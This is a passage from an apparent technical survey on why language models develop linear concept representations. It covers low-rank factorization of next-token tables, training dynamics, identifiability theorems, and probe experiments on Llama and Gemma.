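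Keeping the d strongest patterns gives the closest table of rank d, measured by total squared error. A one-dimensional model would keep gender and lose royalty, so "man" and "king" would have the same vector. With two dimensions, and each side scaled by √σ, the token vectors are (0.66, −0.5) for "man", (−0.66, −0.5) for "woman", (0.66, 0.5) for "king" and (−0.66, 0.5) for "queen". Subtracting "woman" from "man" therefore gives the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king".

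Adding a fifth context, "The tiara belongs to the", which only "queen" can follow, gives the table a third pattern, with a strength of 0.42, that affects the two gender pairs in opposite ways. In a three-dimensional model, the cosine between "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" falls to 0.59. Limiting the model to two patterns removes most of this irregularity and gives a cosine of 0.94.

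Limited width can also make concepts less linear. Suppose we replace the tiara context with four contexts that only "man" and "queen" can follow. That odd pairing becomes the strongest pattern, with σ = 2. A two-dimensional model would keep it along with gender and drop royalty, and the cosine between the two gender differences would be −0.07. Limited width therefore favours linear concepts only if the regularities in the text outweigh the exceptions.

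### From the table to a trained model

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that language models factor a table like this one without constructing it. Their theory gives every context a freely adjustable vector, as in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. They minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty of λ/2 times the total squared length of all the vectors. They let λ shrink to zero to represent training forever.

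Their table is the centred support matrix, which has one column for each distinct context and records which tokens follow it at least once in the training data, but not how often. As in the maximum-margin results, the part of the scores that grows without limit depends only on which tokens never appear after which contexts. The centred support matrix approximates this part. The same group earlier proved that the two match in symmetric cases, and experiments support the match in others.

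The penalty explains why the vectors follow the SVD. An invertible matrix could change how the scores are split between token vectors and context vectors, but the split with the smallest total squared length gives each side the square root of every singular value. If U, Σ and V collect the word vectors, strengths and context vectors of the patterns, then

token vectors = UΣ^½R and context vectors = RᵀΣ^½Vᵀ

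where R can only rotate or reflect the space. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so this theory determines the angles that the probabilities leave open. It also gives each pattern the same direction on both sides. In the four-context example, "king" minus "man" is (0, 1), and so is the vector for "The ruler is a". These are the matched representations that Jiang and colleagues needed for their result on orthogonal concepts. The low cosines between token and context differences in LLaMA-2 are therefore a problem for this theory too, at least as a description of that model.

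A more basic difficulty is that the theorem assumes a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, and therefore no bottleneck. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that a narrower model with d dimensions keeps the d strongest patterns, but their support for this is a small simulation in which a three-dimensional model trained with squared error converged to the three strongest patterns in its data.

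### Strong patterns first

Training time can select patterns even when width does not. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show this by replacing cross-entropy with squared error, which turns their simplified model into a two-layer linear network that earlier researchers had already solved. If the vectors start small and aligned with the patterns, the strength s of each pattern in the model's scores follows

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

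At first s is tiny and grows roughly as exp(2σt), so a pattern with a modestly larger σ soon becomes much stronger than the others. Growth stops when s reaches σ. If both patterns in the four-context table start at one millionth, gender reaches half its final strength at t = 4.1 and royalty at t = 6.9. At t = 4.1, royalty has reached 0.4 per cent of its final strength. As the starting vectors get smaller, each pattern's growth curve approaches a step, which occurs at a time proportional to 1/σ.

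Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is", followed by the name of a plant or animal. The transformer distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20. Finer groups, such as animals that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. They also trained an image network on 100 pictures each of two digits and 10 pictures each of two others. The network learned to tell the common digits apart before it could recognise the rare ones.

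Another of their simulations gave the contexts of common words less weight until every pattern had the same singular value. The model then learned all the patterns at the same time. This is good evidence that the singular values set the order in which the model learns the patterns, though the simulation used squared error, which the proof already covers.

There is no such proof for cross-entropy, because the growth of one pattern affects the others. In simulations, the stronger patterns still grew first but kept growing instead of levelling off. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) warn in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that the two losses produce fundamentally different dynamics, so a proof for one is weak evidence about the other.

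### What the patterns look like in text

In the plant and animal sentences, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals. The second separated mammals from other animals, but it also separated contexts about growing roots from contexts about reproducing with pollen. A single direction thus carried two unrelated distinctions.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that individual patterns were even harder to interpret in ordinary text. They built tables of 1,000 words by 10,000 contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and from Wikipedia articles. Most single patterns had no clear meaning, but combinations of signs were easier to interpret. In TinyStories, words with positive entries in both of the first two patterns were verbs, the sign in the third separated past from present tense, and the fifth identified "-ing" forms. Other combinations identified proper names,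 prepositions, months and numbers.

This evidence has limits. Five to seven signs divide the vocabulary into 32 to 128 groups, and only some of the groups were coherent. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave richer groups, but computing the full table for its training text would have taken too much computation, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis decomposed GPT-2's own token vectors instead. The result shows that the vectors have meaningful structure, but not that the structure came from the support matrix.

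A group of words that share several signs is also different from a concept direction. Grouping by signs gives a region of the space, not parallel differences between counterfactual pairs. Compression does help with linearity in the measurement sense, because words with similar rows in the table get similar vectors. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) uses this closeness to explain why linear probes work. If n tokens of one class, such as place names, all have vectors close to some ḡ, then

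log Σ exp(f·g(y)) ≈ f·ḡ + log n

where the sum runs over the class. The left side measures how strongly the context favours place names, and the right side is linear in the context vector f. A probe can therefore use the single direction ḡ. The argument needs words of the same class to occur in similar contexts, which is an assumption about the text.

### An exact solution for narrow word-vector models

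Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a case with a real bottleneck. Word2vec is an older method that trains word vectors to predict which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation that is accurate for short vectors, used one vector per word instead of the usual two, and weighted the word pairs so that common words would not dominate. Completing the square then turns the loss for words i and j into a constant plus a multiple of (w_i·w_j − M_ij)², where, in the simplest case,

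M_ij = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

and r is how many times more often the words co-occur than chance would predict. If they co-occur three times as often, M is 1, close to the PMI of 1.10. If they never co-occur, M is −2, while PMI is minus infinity.

The best vectors of width d therefore come from the d strongest patterns in M. Zhao and Thrampoulidis could only conjecture this selection rule for language models. Karkada and colleagues also found that, from a very small random start, the model learns the patterns one at a time. A pattern of strength λ takes a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/s₀) to learn, where s₀ is its initial strength. Their argument for random starts is not fully rigorous. Width and training time both limit how many patterns a model learns without changing the patterns themselves, so a wide model stopped early has learned the same patterns as a narrow model trained to the end.

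In a test on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the approximate model solved 65.1 per cent of standard analogies, against 68.0 per cent for word2vec. Vectors built directly from the strongest patterns in M solved 66.3 per cent. Vectors built the same way from PMI solved 8.4 per cent, because minimising squared error uses most of the available dimensions to fit pairs that rarely or never co-occur. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of table, and "the strongest patterns in the text" is undefined until the table is specified.

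The first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. By the hundredth, the patterns had no obvious meaning. The difference between the two words in a counterfactual pair did not line up with any single pattern. For pairs such as "went" and "going", a handful of the strongest patterns accounted for most of the difference, and many of these related to history or change over time.

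Karkada and colleagues describe each pair difference as a shared signal plus random noise. As the width grows, the model first captures more of the signal. After that, the extra patterns add mainly noise, and the differences become less parallel, as they did when the tiara example went from two dimensions to three. Analogy scores can stay high anyway, because words lie further apart when there are more dimensions. "Tokyo" may therefore remain the nearest word to "Japan" plus "Paris" minus "France" even though the error has grown. This also helps explain why analogies already appear in the strongest patterns, improve as more patterns are included, and then level off, an observation that Korchinski and colleagues set out to reproduce.

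The solution applies to symmetric counts of how often words appear near each other, but a language model has separate vectors for contexts and tokens, and its contexts can be thousands of tokens long.

### When every context has one next word

Long contexts are a problem for the whole approach because they almost never repeat, so their columns in the support matrix each contain a single 1. If every context has one next token and all tokens are equally common, the centred table's nonzero singular values are all equal. No pattern is then stronger than any other, and the table doesn't show that "king" and "queen" have something in common.

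When tokens have unequal frequencies, the distinctions between them no longer all have the same strength, but the differences in strength don't reflect meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider a case in which half of the tokens follow R contexts each and the other half follow one each. Distinctions among the common tokens have strength √R, the contrast between common and rare tokens has strength √((R + 1)/2), and distinctions among the rare tokens have strength 1. The model would learn which tokens are common, but nothing else that they share.

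Zhao and Thrampoulidis reply that the model is also trained on every shorter beginning of a passage. A context such as "she was so" occurs many times, followed by different words, and these short contexts connect words that long ones leave separate. However, their tables contained only frequent contexts of two to six tokens, which is the case most favourable to the theory.

Zhao and colleagues tested the unfavourable case. The early similarity they found with coloured shapes also appeared in two more elaborate artificial languages. In one, which had ten subject classes and ten verb classes, the classes of a sentence's subject and verb together determined the class of its object. At epoch 30 of 10,000, contexts that shared a subject or verb class had similar vectors, but this similarity had weakened by the end of training. The other language used nested brackets, and the last word had to match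 an earlier word whose position depended on the nesting. There the shared structure peaked later and never fully disappeared. The similarity also appeared when the researchers compared only contexts with different next words, so it did not come merely from contexts with the same next word clustering together.

These results suggest that limited width is not the only cause. With the coloured shapes and the subject–verb sentences, the widest models had the strongest shared structure early in training, even though they had the most room to represent the concepts without it. Width had more effect on how long the structure lasted. In the language with brackets, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider ones.

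To find another cause, Zhao and colleagues studied a simpler model in which a context vector is the sum of the vectors for the context's tokens, rescaled to length 1. Updating the vector for "red" moves every context that contains "red", whatever its next word. The support matrix leaves out this similarity between contexts that share tokens, and so does any theory that gives each context its own free vector. They prove that, under certain conditions on the starting point, the first step of gradient descent makes contexts with shared attributes more similar. They also prove that, at the lowest possible loss, this similarity is gone and all the outputs are equally far apart. Without the rescaling, the shared structure would remain.

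The proof of the first result covers an easier task than the one the transformers faced. Its inputs contain the shared attribute itself, whereas the transformers saw tokens such as "dark red" and "light red" and had to learn that these belonged together. The experiments also repeated the same data up to 10,000 times, while developers usually train large models on mostly fresh text. If ordinary training ends before the later phase, large models might keep the early structure, but Zhao and colleagues leave this open. They also did not determine whether the short, repeated contexts at the start of each passage help create the structure.

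### Commonness times usefulness

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a 2026 paper, gives a more general rule for which information a model keeps under compression. It starts with a fixed dictionary of interactions, which are combinations of input features that might help predict the next token. The model must pass this information through a low-dimensional bottleneck. Under next-token cross-entropy, it favors interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, each one's priority is its frequency multiplied by its usefulness.

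A calculation with squared error shows why a product is plausible. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be uncorrelated features, and suppose that feature k contributes b_k z_k to the scores. Leaving it out adds

Var(z_k) · |b_k|²

to the average error. The first factor measures how much the feature varies in the data and the second how much it changes the predictions. With room for d features, the model loses least by keeping those with the largest products. A feature that is present in 1 per cent of contexts and shifts a score by 4 has a product of about 0.16. One that is present in 10 per cent and shifts a score by 1 has a product of 0.09, so the rarer feature would win. The four-context table follows the same rule, since gender's squared singular value of 3 is the sum of three contexts with a squared effect of 1 each.

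Real features are usually correlated, so scoring them one by one makes no sense. If "queen" and "tiara" tend to occur together, either can supply much of the same information. In the squared-error version, one first whitens the features, making them uncorrelated with equal variance, and then finds the d directions in which the predictions change most. The result is a subspace, and replacing the features with an equivalent set of weighted sums, such as the sum and difference of "female" and "royal", doesn't change it. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reaches the same kind of conclusion for cross-entropy. In general, the bottleneck selects a whitened subspace of interactions rather than a list of named concepts.

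The paper tests the theory in artificial settings, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models. In all three, linear probes most easily read the directions the theory picked out. In the controlled settings, steering along those directions was also the most effective and had the fewest side effects. The main restriction is the fixed dictionary, which requires a researcher to list the candidate interactions in advance. A real transformer builds its own combinations as it trains, and the rule cannot rank any that are missing from the list.

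### Which concepts, and in what order

The compression view predicts that the concept with the stronger pattern will become linear first in training and will still be linear in narrower models, and that changing how often a concept's contexts appear can change its place in the order. The other explanations don't predict which of two concepts a model will represent if it has room for only one. The criterion of proportional log-odds determines whether a concept is linear in a given model, and the theorems about gradient descent show that each concept they cover has its own limiting direction.

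Large-scale training does not fit well with the idea that models simply add one pattern after another. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effective rank of the vectors, roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variation, in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The effective rank moved both up and down over three phases, whereas learning one pattern at a time would make it rise steadily. In one phase, the models preserved variation along the dominant directions while variation along the others shrank. This is closer to the compression view, but it happened after an earlier phase, not at the start of training.

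A sharper test would compute the strengths of particular concepts from the training text and compare them with the order in which a large model learns those concepts. Building the full support matrix would take too much computation, and almost every long context would have only one entry in it. A practical test therefore needs a rule for which contexts count as similar before it can measure a concept's strength, and the theories with free context vectors don't provide one.

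## The view that linearity belongs to the predictions, not to the model

The explanations so far concern how a single model comes to have linear concepts. Marconato and colleagues instead ask whether, if one model has a linear property such as parallel differences for gender, every other model that gives the same next-token probabilities must have it too. If so, the property depends only on the predictions, whatever the model's architecture and training.

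This would explain why linear concepts are so widespread, but not why they exist. The theorems show that either all models with a given set of predictions have the property or none do, without establishing which. They also don't depend on what the strings mean. Marconato and colleagues point out that the difference between two random strings, such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te", could be parallel to the difference between two others. If "king" and "queen" show this pattern and random strings don't, the reason must lie outside the theorems, most obviously in regularities in the text.

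### When two models must match up to a matrix

Statisticians call a model identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer changes the parameters but not the predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved a weaker form of identifiability in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. In a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predictions determine the context vectors and token vectors up to a linear map.

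The proof concerns two models of the same width d, one with vectors f and g and the other with f̃ and g̃. It assumes that after any given text, each token has the same probability in both models, and it has four steps.

1. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds. For any text x, any token y and a fixed reference token y₀, the log-odds identity gives f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)).
2. By the diversity condition, there are d tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and make the matching differences from the other model the columns of L̃. Then Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x).
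3. L is invertible, so f(x) = B f̃(x), where B = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ. This matrix does not depend on the text.
4. The context vectors f(x) span the whole space, which is possible only if B is invertible. Putting f = B f̃ back into step 1 shows that each token difference in the second model is Bᵀ times the matching difference in the first.

In the four-word example, let y₀ be "man". In the original version, the differences for "woman" and "king" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so L is the identity matrix. After the change of matrix, they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so B = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. Multiplying the altered context vector (0.5, 1.5) by B gives the original context vector, (0.5, 2). These three words determine B, which recovers the original context vector for every text.

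Roeder and colleagues required both models to meet the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues show that only one model needs to meet it. They also state the result for differences between token vectors instead of the vectors themselves, because adding the same vector to every token vector doesn't change the probabilities.

All models with the same width and the same predictions therefore share any property that multiplication by an invertible matrix preserves. This includes parallel differences and the existence of a probe or a steering vector, but not angles. If one of these models lacks such a property, they all do. For example, the earlier three-dimensional model predicted almost perfectly, but its two gender differences were at right angles. It meets the diversity condition, so no three-dimensional model with exactly its predictions has parallel gender differences.

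The theorem relates two learned models to each other. It does not show whether either model recovers the quantities that generated the text, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses.

The diversity condition is probably easy to meet. It needs at least d + 1 tokens, and language models have many more. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialized token vectors almost always span the space. In one experiment, they trained two networks to predict words, using two-dimensional vectors so that they could plot them. The two plots looked different, but a linear map fitted after training brought one close to the other.

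### Parts of the vectors that the predictions don't use

Marconato and colleagues also worked out what happens without the diversity condition or equal widths. Part of a context vector may then have a dot product of zero with every token difference, so it never affects a probability. Likewise, part of a token difference may have a dot product of zero with every context vector.

They write M for the subspace of context vectors that affects the scores, and N for the matching subspace of token differences. Let P_F be the projection onto the span of the context vectors and P_G the projection onto the span of the token differences. Then M is the set of all outputs of P_F P_G, and N is the set of vectors orthogonal to every vector that P_F P_G sends to zero. Projecting the context vector onto M and the token difference onto N leaves their dot product unchanged.

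M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of the table of log-odds against y₀, with a row for each token and a column for each text. The two subspaces can still differ. If every context vector lies along (1, 0) and every token difference along (1, 1), then M is the line through (1, 0) and N is the line through (1, 1).

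By Theorem 5, two models have the same probabilities if and only if they are "extended-linearly equivalent". This means that they have the same effective complexity, an invertible linear map connects their context vectors within M, another connects their token differences within N, and the two maps together preserve every dot product. The proof follows the four steps above, with projections and pseudo-inverses in place of inverses, and then compares ranks to show that the dimensions match.

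The theorem covers models of different widths, but it also shows that such models can rarely give identical predictions. If a model with 4,096 dimensions meets the diversity condition, its effective complexity is 4,096, so no model with 2,304 dimensions can match its predictions exactly.

The predictions don't constrain the part of a context vector outside M. Marconato and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Let these be "they", "she" and "he". The first entry of a context vector adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels when the scores are turned into probabilities. In the table, the bent model replaces this entry with its square.

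| Text | Original context vector | Bent context vector | they | she | he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Both models give the probabilities in the last three columns. Suppose B is text A plus a hint that the person is a woman, and D is text C plus the same hint. In the original model, the hint adds (1, 1) to both A and C. In the bent model, it adds (1, 1) to A but (3, 1) to C, so the differences are no longer parallel.

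By Theorem 15, if two token differences are parallel within N, the matching differences in any model with the same predictions are parallel within that model's own N. This follows from the criterion of proportional log-odds, which depends only on probabilities and, without the diversity condition, tests for parallelism within N. The theorem doesn't guarantee parallelism outside N, although trained models seem to have parallel differences there too.

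### Asking the model a question

Parallel token differences are of little use for describing concepts such as the language of a whole passage. For these, Marconato and colleagues use relational linearity, an idea that goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001. They split the input into a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model computes one context vector for the text alone, f(s), and another for the text followed by the question, f(s + q). Relational linearity concerns how f(s + q) is related to f(s).

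In the simplest case, the relation is linear if there are a matrix R and a vector r such that, for every text s,

f(s + q) = R f(s) + r

The definition only requires this within a chosen subspace Γ, which contains the token differences that matter for the answer. For a yes-or-no question, Γ can be the line along w = g(yes) − g(no). Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

log [p(yes | s + q) / p(no | s + q)] = (Rᵀw)·f(s) + w·r

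The right side is a linear probe, with weights Rᵀw and a constant term w·r. So if the relation is linear, a probe on the text alone can predict how the model would answer the question. The probe predicts the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so if the model classifies a Dutch sentence as English, the probe will too.

Some questions meet the definition trivially. For example, an instruction to reply "42" makes the answer independent of the preceding text, so R can be zero.

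Relational linearity can also yield steering vectors. Suppose each of several yes-or-no questions has its own probe weights p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Adding v to the context vector changes the answer to question 0 alone if v is orthogonal to all the other weights but not to p₀. Such a v exists only if p₀ is not a weighted sum of the other weights. Marconato and colleagues' proof that v exists assumes only that the union of the other questions' subspaces does not contain the whole subspace of question 0, which is too weak. If p₀ = p₁ + p₂, their condition holds, but any v orthogonal to p₁ and p₂ is also orthogonal to p₀.

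### All or none

Theorem 14 shows that models with the same predictions either all have relational linearity or all lack it, provided that the subspace Γ lies within N and the directions that the probe reads from f(s) lie within M.

When the models have equal widths and meet the diversity condition, M and N are the whole space, so both conditions hold. If the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are p·f(s) + b in one model, they are the same in the other model, and since f(s) = B f̃(s), they equal (Bᵀp)·f̃(s) + b. The second model therefore also has a linear probe, with weights Bᵀp.

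The pronoun example shows why the probe must stay within M. Suppose that, after a follow-up question, the log-odds of "she" over "they" equal the first entry of the original context vector, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four texts. A linear probe can recover these log-odds exactly. In the bent model the log-odds are the same, but the first entries are 0, 1, 1 and 4. The only linear probe that fits texts A, B and C predicts 4 for text D, but the correct value is 2.

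In this example, the first entry stores something that affects a later answer but not the next word. The condition on M excludes such cases by requiring the answer to depend only on features of the text that also affect the next token. This is plausible for the language a text is written in, since the word after an English passage is usually English. It is less obvious for truth, since whether "The capital city of Laos is Vienna." is true may have little effect on how the next sentence begins.

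Strictly, any effect is enough, however small. But two real models never make exactly the same predictions, and if the effect is small, their vectors could differ greatly even when their predictions differ only slightly.

### Models that almost agree

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with nearly equal predictions must have nearly equivalent vectors. They first measured the difference in predictions by KL divergence and showed that a small divergence does not guarantee this. For any divergence above zero, they constructed two models whose predictions differ by less than that amount but whose context vectors are far from linearly related.

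Their construction moves some token vectors into each other's places, along with the matching context vectors. Here is a small version of it:

| Word | Original token vector | Swapped token vector |
|---|---|---|
| man | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| woman | (0, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| queen | (−10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| king | (0, −10) | (0, −10) |

Suppose there are four texts, each pointing clearly to one word, and that each text's context vector is the word's vector divided by 10. Both models then give the right word a probability of 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is 0.00045. In the original model, "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" are both (−10, 10), so gender is perfectly linear. In the swapped model they are (−20, 0) and (0, 20), which are at right angles, so gender is not linear at all. Making the token vectors longer brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing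 the angle.

The KL divergence barely reflects the difference because it weights each token by its probability. After the text that points to "man", the swapped model makes "woman" about 22,000 times less likely than the original model does, but "woman" had a probability of only 0.00005 in the original model. The proof by Roeder and colleagues, however, uses the log-odds of d tokens after every text, no matter how improbable those tokens are.

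Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. As they lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of vectors exactly, stayed at 0.001 or below.

The result also applies to training. If each passage in a dataset is always followed by the same token, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have unrelated vectors. Most long passages meet this condition because they rarely occur more than once in a dataset.

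One ambiguous text is enough to rule out the swapped model, though. Suppose we add the text "The person is a", after which "man" and "woman" should be equally likely. The original model can use the context vector (1, 1), which gives both words a score of 10 and gives "king" and "queen" a score of −10. In the swapped model, "man" and "woman" have opposite vectors, so they score equally only if the first entry of the context vector is 0. "King" and "queen" then get at least half of the probability, however long the vectors are. How tightly real text determines a model's geometry may therefore depend on how many texts have several likely next words, and on which words those are.

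#### A distance that does work

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between predictions that does limit the difference between vectors. They call it the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token y, let ψ be the standard deviation, across texts, of its log-odds against y₀ in one model, and let ψ′ be the same quantity in the other. The main term is the standard deviation across texts of

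log p(y | x) / ψ − log p′(y | x) / ψ′

for the token where it is largest. The full distance includes a similar term for y₀ and two more with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged, plus small terms that compare the scales ψ and ψ′. Unlike the KL divergence, it does not discount improbable tokens. In the simulation it stayed at about 1.32 while the divergence fell almost to zero.

If the distance is at most ε, the theorem guarantees that a measure of dissimilarity between the models' vectors is at most 2dε. The measure runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is about 0.00012 for a model as wide as LLaMA-2. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. In their experiments, the distance and the dissimilarity rose and fell together even when the distance was much too large for the bound to be informative.

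Training also doesn't directly optimize for the kind of agreement that would be sufficient under the theorem. Minimizing cross-entropy pushes a model's KL divergence from the text towards zero, but it barely constrains the log-odds between two words that are both very unlikely.

#### What trained networks do

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers that used vectors with two entries on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Two training runs reached nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. The pictures of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships in one run, and between those of automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee equivalent vectors. However, the two networks' predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them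 was about 1.1.

More encouragingly, larger networks seem to learn more similar solutions. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts for each size and context vectors that always had two entries. Networks with larger hidden layers ended up closer to each other in the new distance, and their vectors were more similar. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that models moved towards linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and longer training. The identifiability theorems don't explain why larger networks would reach more similar solutions.

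### Zero probabilities and different vocabularies

Marconato and colleagues set out a simple argument that two separate models should agree. If each has enough capacity to reproduce the distribution of real text, and training finds the best solution, then both match that distribution and therefore each other. They explain that this may fail because developers fix the width in advance, and perhaps no width is large enough. Some sequences also have zero probability in real text, which softmax cannot produce.

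When neither of two words can follow a text, the text doesn't determine the odds between them, as in the latent model of Jiang and colleagues. Two models can both approach the true probabilities while their log-odds for such a pair diverge. Getting closer to the true probabilities therefore doesn't force the models to match each other in the way the theorems require.

The theorems also assume that both models have the same vocabulary. Models from different developers usually don't, so the theorems don't cover most of the comparisons that make linear concepts look universal. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a version of Theorem 5 may hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities, but they have not proved it.

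### A test in Llama and Gemma

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* tested whether relations are linear in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both tuned to follow instructions. Marconato and the other researchers chose four properties of a sentence: which of 20 languages it is in, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They used between 8,000 and 10,000 sentences for each property.

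For each sentence, they recorded the model's hidden state from the sentence alone. Separately, they asked the model the question and recorded the probability of each permitted answer, such as "past", "present" and "future". They then trained a linear probe, followed by softmax, to predict these probabilities from the hidden state, and tested it on the held-out 20 per cent of sentences. As a baseline, they trained the same probe with the hidden states shuffled among the sentences.

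The table gives results for layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers. F1 measures how well the probe's top answer agrees with the model's, and 1 means perfect agreement. The KL divergence compares their full probability distributions and would be 0 if relational linearity held exactly.

| Property | F1 | F1, shuffled | KL | KL, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
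| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Llama's answers about facts and opinions scored 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always giving the most common answer. The probe still predicted most of Llama's answers.

Gemma's results were weaker. For truth, F1 was 0.90 and the divergence was 0.42. The probe predicted most of Gemma's answers about tense, with a divergence of about 0.23. For language, F1 was only 0.62 and the divergence was 2.19. Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every question about facts and opinions. That case resembles the instruction to reply "42", and the probe's score on it means little.

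An earlier method by Hernandez and colleagues estimates the matrix R from a few examples by approximating the model's computation with a linear one. It did about as well as the new probe on truth but missed most of the other relations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older method needed a different prompt, and with that prompt Gemma tended to answer "Arabic" or "Swahili" whatever the language.

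The wording of the question made little difference in Llama. When the researchers asked the question about language in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese, F1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Changing the permitted answers about truth from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" changed F1 by only 0.01. In Gemma, F1 for language ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, and the choice of answer words for truth mattered in the early layers but hardly at all by the middle ones.

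These results are good evidence that some relations are close to linear in Llama, but the experiments differed from the definition in two ways. The definition covers every possible text, while the researchers used short sentences for which the question has a clear answer. They also put the question before the sentence and a cue such as "Truthfulness:" after it, instead of appending the question to the text. They acknowledge that the result might not hold for the definition as originally worded.

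The experiment does not test the all-or-none theorem. Llama and Gemma have different vocabularies, widths and predictions, so the theorem allows language to be nearly linear in one but not the other. Testing it would require models that share a vocabulary and predict almost identically, such as models from two training runs of the same network.

The results by layer are also hard to explain with the theory. Probes for language and tense already did well in the early layers, and probes for truth and for facts and opinions did best in the middle ones. In the last layers, the KL divergence often rose again in Llama and always rose again in Gemma. The theorems apply only to the final layer, so the relations were closest to linear in layers that the theorems don't cover.

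## The view that models recover the hidden variables behind text

Unlike the identifiability theorems, which compare one trained model with another, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with the process that produced its training text. The paper treats concepts as latent variables behind the text and argues that a model that predicts well must have context vectors that are linear in what the text reveals about those variables.

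### A less restrictive model of text

Let c be a complete list of concept values, such as female, royal and past tense. In the process that Liu and colleagues assume, the text x and the next token y both depend on c:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c)

The concepts may depend on each other in any way. Different combinations of concepts can produce the same text, so the text may not reveal the concepts with certainty. For example, the probability of "female" given the text "The monarch adjusted the tiara", called its posterior, might be 0.9.

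The latent model of Jiang and colleagues doesn't allow for such partial evidence. It also gives every list of values its own token, and their first theorem requires that each concept's odds not depend on the other concepts. Liu and colleagues drop all three restrictions and don't appeal to gradient descent, but they require the diversity condition and a model whose probabilities match the true ones.

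They also assume that the text affects the next token only through c. If a story introduces a character named Xanthe, the next token may be part of her name, so c must include the name. In general, c has to contain everything in the text that matters for the next token, including much that people wouldn't call a concept.

### The log-posterior theorem

According to the main theorem,

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

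The bracket is a vector with one entry for every possible c, and A and b are the same for all texts. The derivation has four steps.

1. If the model's probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y) for every c that can produce y.
2. The left side doesn't depend on c, so one can average the right side over c with weights p(c | y). The first term becomes a weighted sum of log posteriors and the second a constant for each token. The third becomes a remainder, h_y(x).
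3. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ and using the log-odds identity gives f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + constant − [h_y(x) − h_y₀(x)].
4. By the diversity condition, d of these equations are enough to solve for f(x).

The only approximation is to drop the remainders.

With a single binary concept, the formula becomes simpler. The weights p(c | y) − p(c | y₀) add up to zero, because both terms are probability distributions over c. The two columns of A are therefore opposite vectors, a and −a, and

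f(x) ≈ a log [p(female | x) / p(male | x)] + b

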